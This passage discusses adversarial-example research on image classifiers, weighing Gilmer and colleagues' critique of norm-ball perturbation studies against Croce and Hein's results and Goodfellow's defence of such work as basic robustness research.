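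Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the norm-ball problem as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to other problems. A small ball also makes automatic scoring possible, since every image in it can keep the original's label. Gilmer and colleagues judge that solutions have not carried over, because the best defences optimise for the ball and do not generalise. This is too pessimistic for masking budgets, since norm-ball training gave most of the benefit of training on the sigma-map in Croce and Hein's experiments, at least when the number of changed pixels was limited.

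Goodfellow also defends studying small perturbations as basic research into how networks fail, which doesn't require an attacker. *Adversarial Examples* places them under robustness, which concerns worn sensors and small shifts in the data. On either view, a network whose output changes when every pixel shifts by one level has a fault worth fixing, even if nobody exploits it.
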